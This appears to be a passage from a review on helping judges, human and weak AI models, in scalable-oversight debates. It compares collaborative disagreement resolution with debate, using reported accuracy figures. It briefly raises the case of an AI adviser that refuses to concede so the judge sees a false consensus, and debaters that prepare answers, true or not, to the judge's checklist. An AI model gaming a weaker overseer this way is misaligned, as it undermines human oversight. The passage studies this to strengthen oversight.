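Even experienced courtroom judges need help. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews experiments and field studies and concludes that judges rely heavily on intuitive reasoning when they decide cases. An earlier paper, *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007), also examines judges' decisions. *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2017) discusses remedies for unconscious bias, including training, auditing and changes to courtroom practice.

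A checklist of critical questions would make judges consider the conditions they skip when they rely on intuition, but evidence that they rely on intuition doesn't show that a checklist corrects the problem. To find out, researchers would have to give judges the same cases with and without the checklist, and include cases in which the intuitive answer is right. A judge who treats every unticked item as a reason to reject would flag too many arguments as faulty, as the two-stage program does.

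### Letting the advisers settle the dispute

Another approach is to have the advisers resolve their disagreement before the judge rules. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, two models start with different answers to a question. On each turn, they look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and the judge, a weaker model, then gives the verdict.

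The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one adviser had initially answered correctly. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with debate. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the method beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for two stronger groups. The researchers suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself.

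With this method, though, the judges did little judging. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. The verdicts therefore mostly reflect how well the advisers settled their differences. A judge who always took the stronger adviser's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time.

Part of the method's lead also comes from how badly debate did. Judges who read a separate case from each adviser, with no exchange between them, were right 57.0% of the time, well above the figure for debate. On the hardest questions, from Humanity's Last Exam, judges were right about 57% of the time with separate cases from GPT-4o and Claude, but only about 38% of the time with the collaborative method, in which the two models tried to agree and the one with the right answer often gave it up.

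The method also depends on cooperative advisers. An adviser trained to get its own answer accepted could refuse to change that answer until the other gave in, and the judge would then see a consensus without the other's objections.

### Aids tested on debate judges

Few of these aids have been tested on judges of AI debates. The experiments on disagreement resolution compared it directly with debate, and Carro and colleagues pooled the votes of people who had read the same debate. The work on critical questions used isolated arguments, political speech and moral dilemmas, and the training studies used lessons and quizzes. Learning the names of fallacies may not be enough, because judges in the experiment by Liu and colleagues who said they knew a technique were no more resistant to it.

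A direct test would give all judges the transcript but only some of them the critical questions. Half of the debates would include an endorsement from the liver specialist, and half would include one from the skin specialist. If the questions help, they will widen the difference in how much the two endorsements sway the verdict, rather than merely weakening both.

The researchers would then have to repeat the test with debaters trained against judges who use the questions. A debater that has learned the questions can prepare an answer to each one, true or not, so the questions will help only if the critic or a document can show which answers are false.
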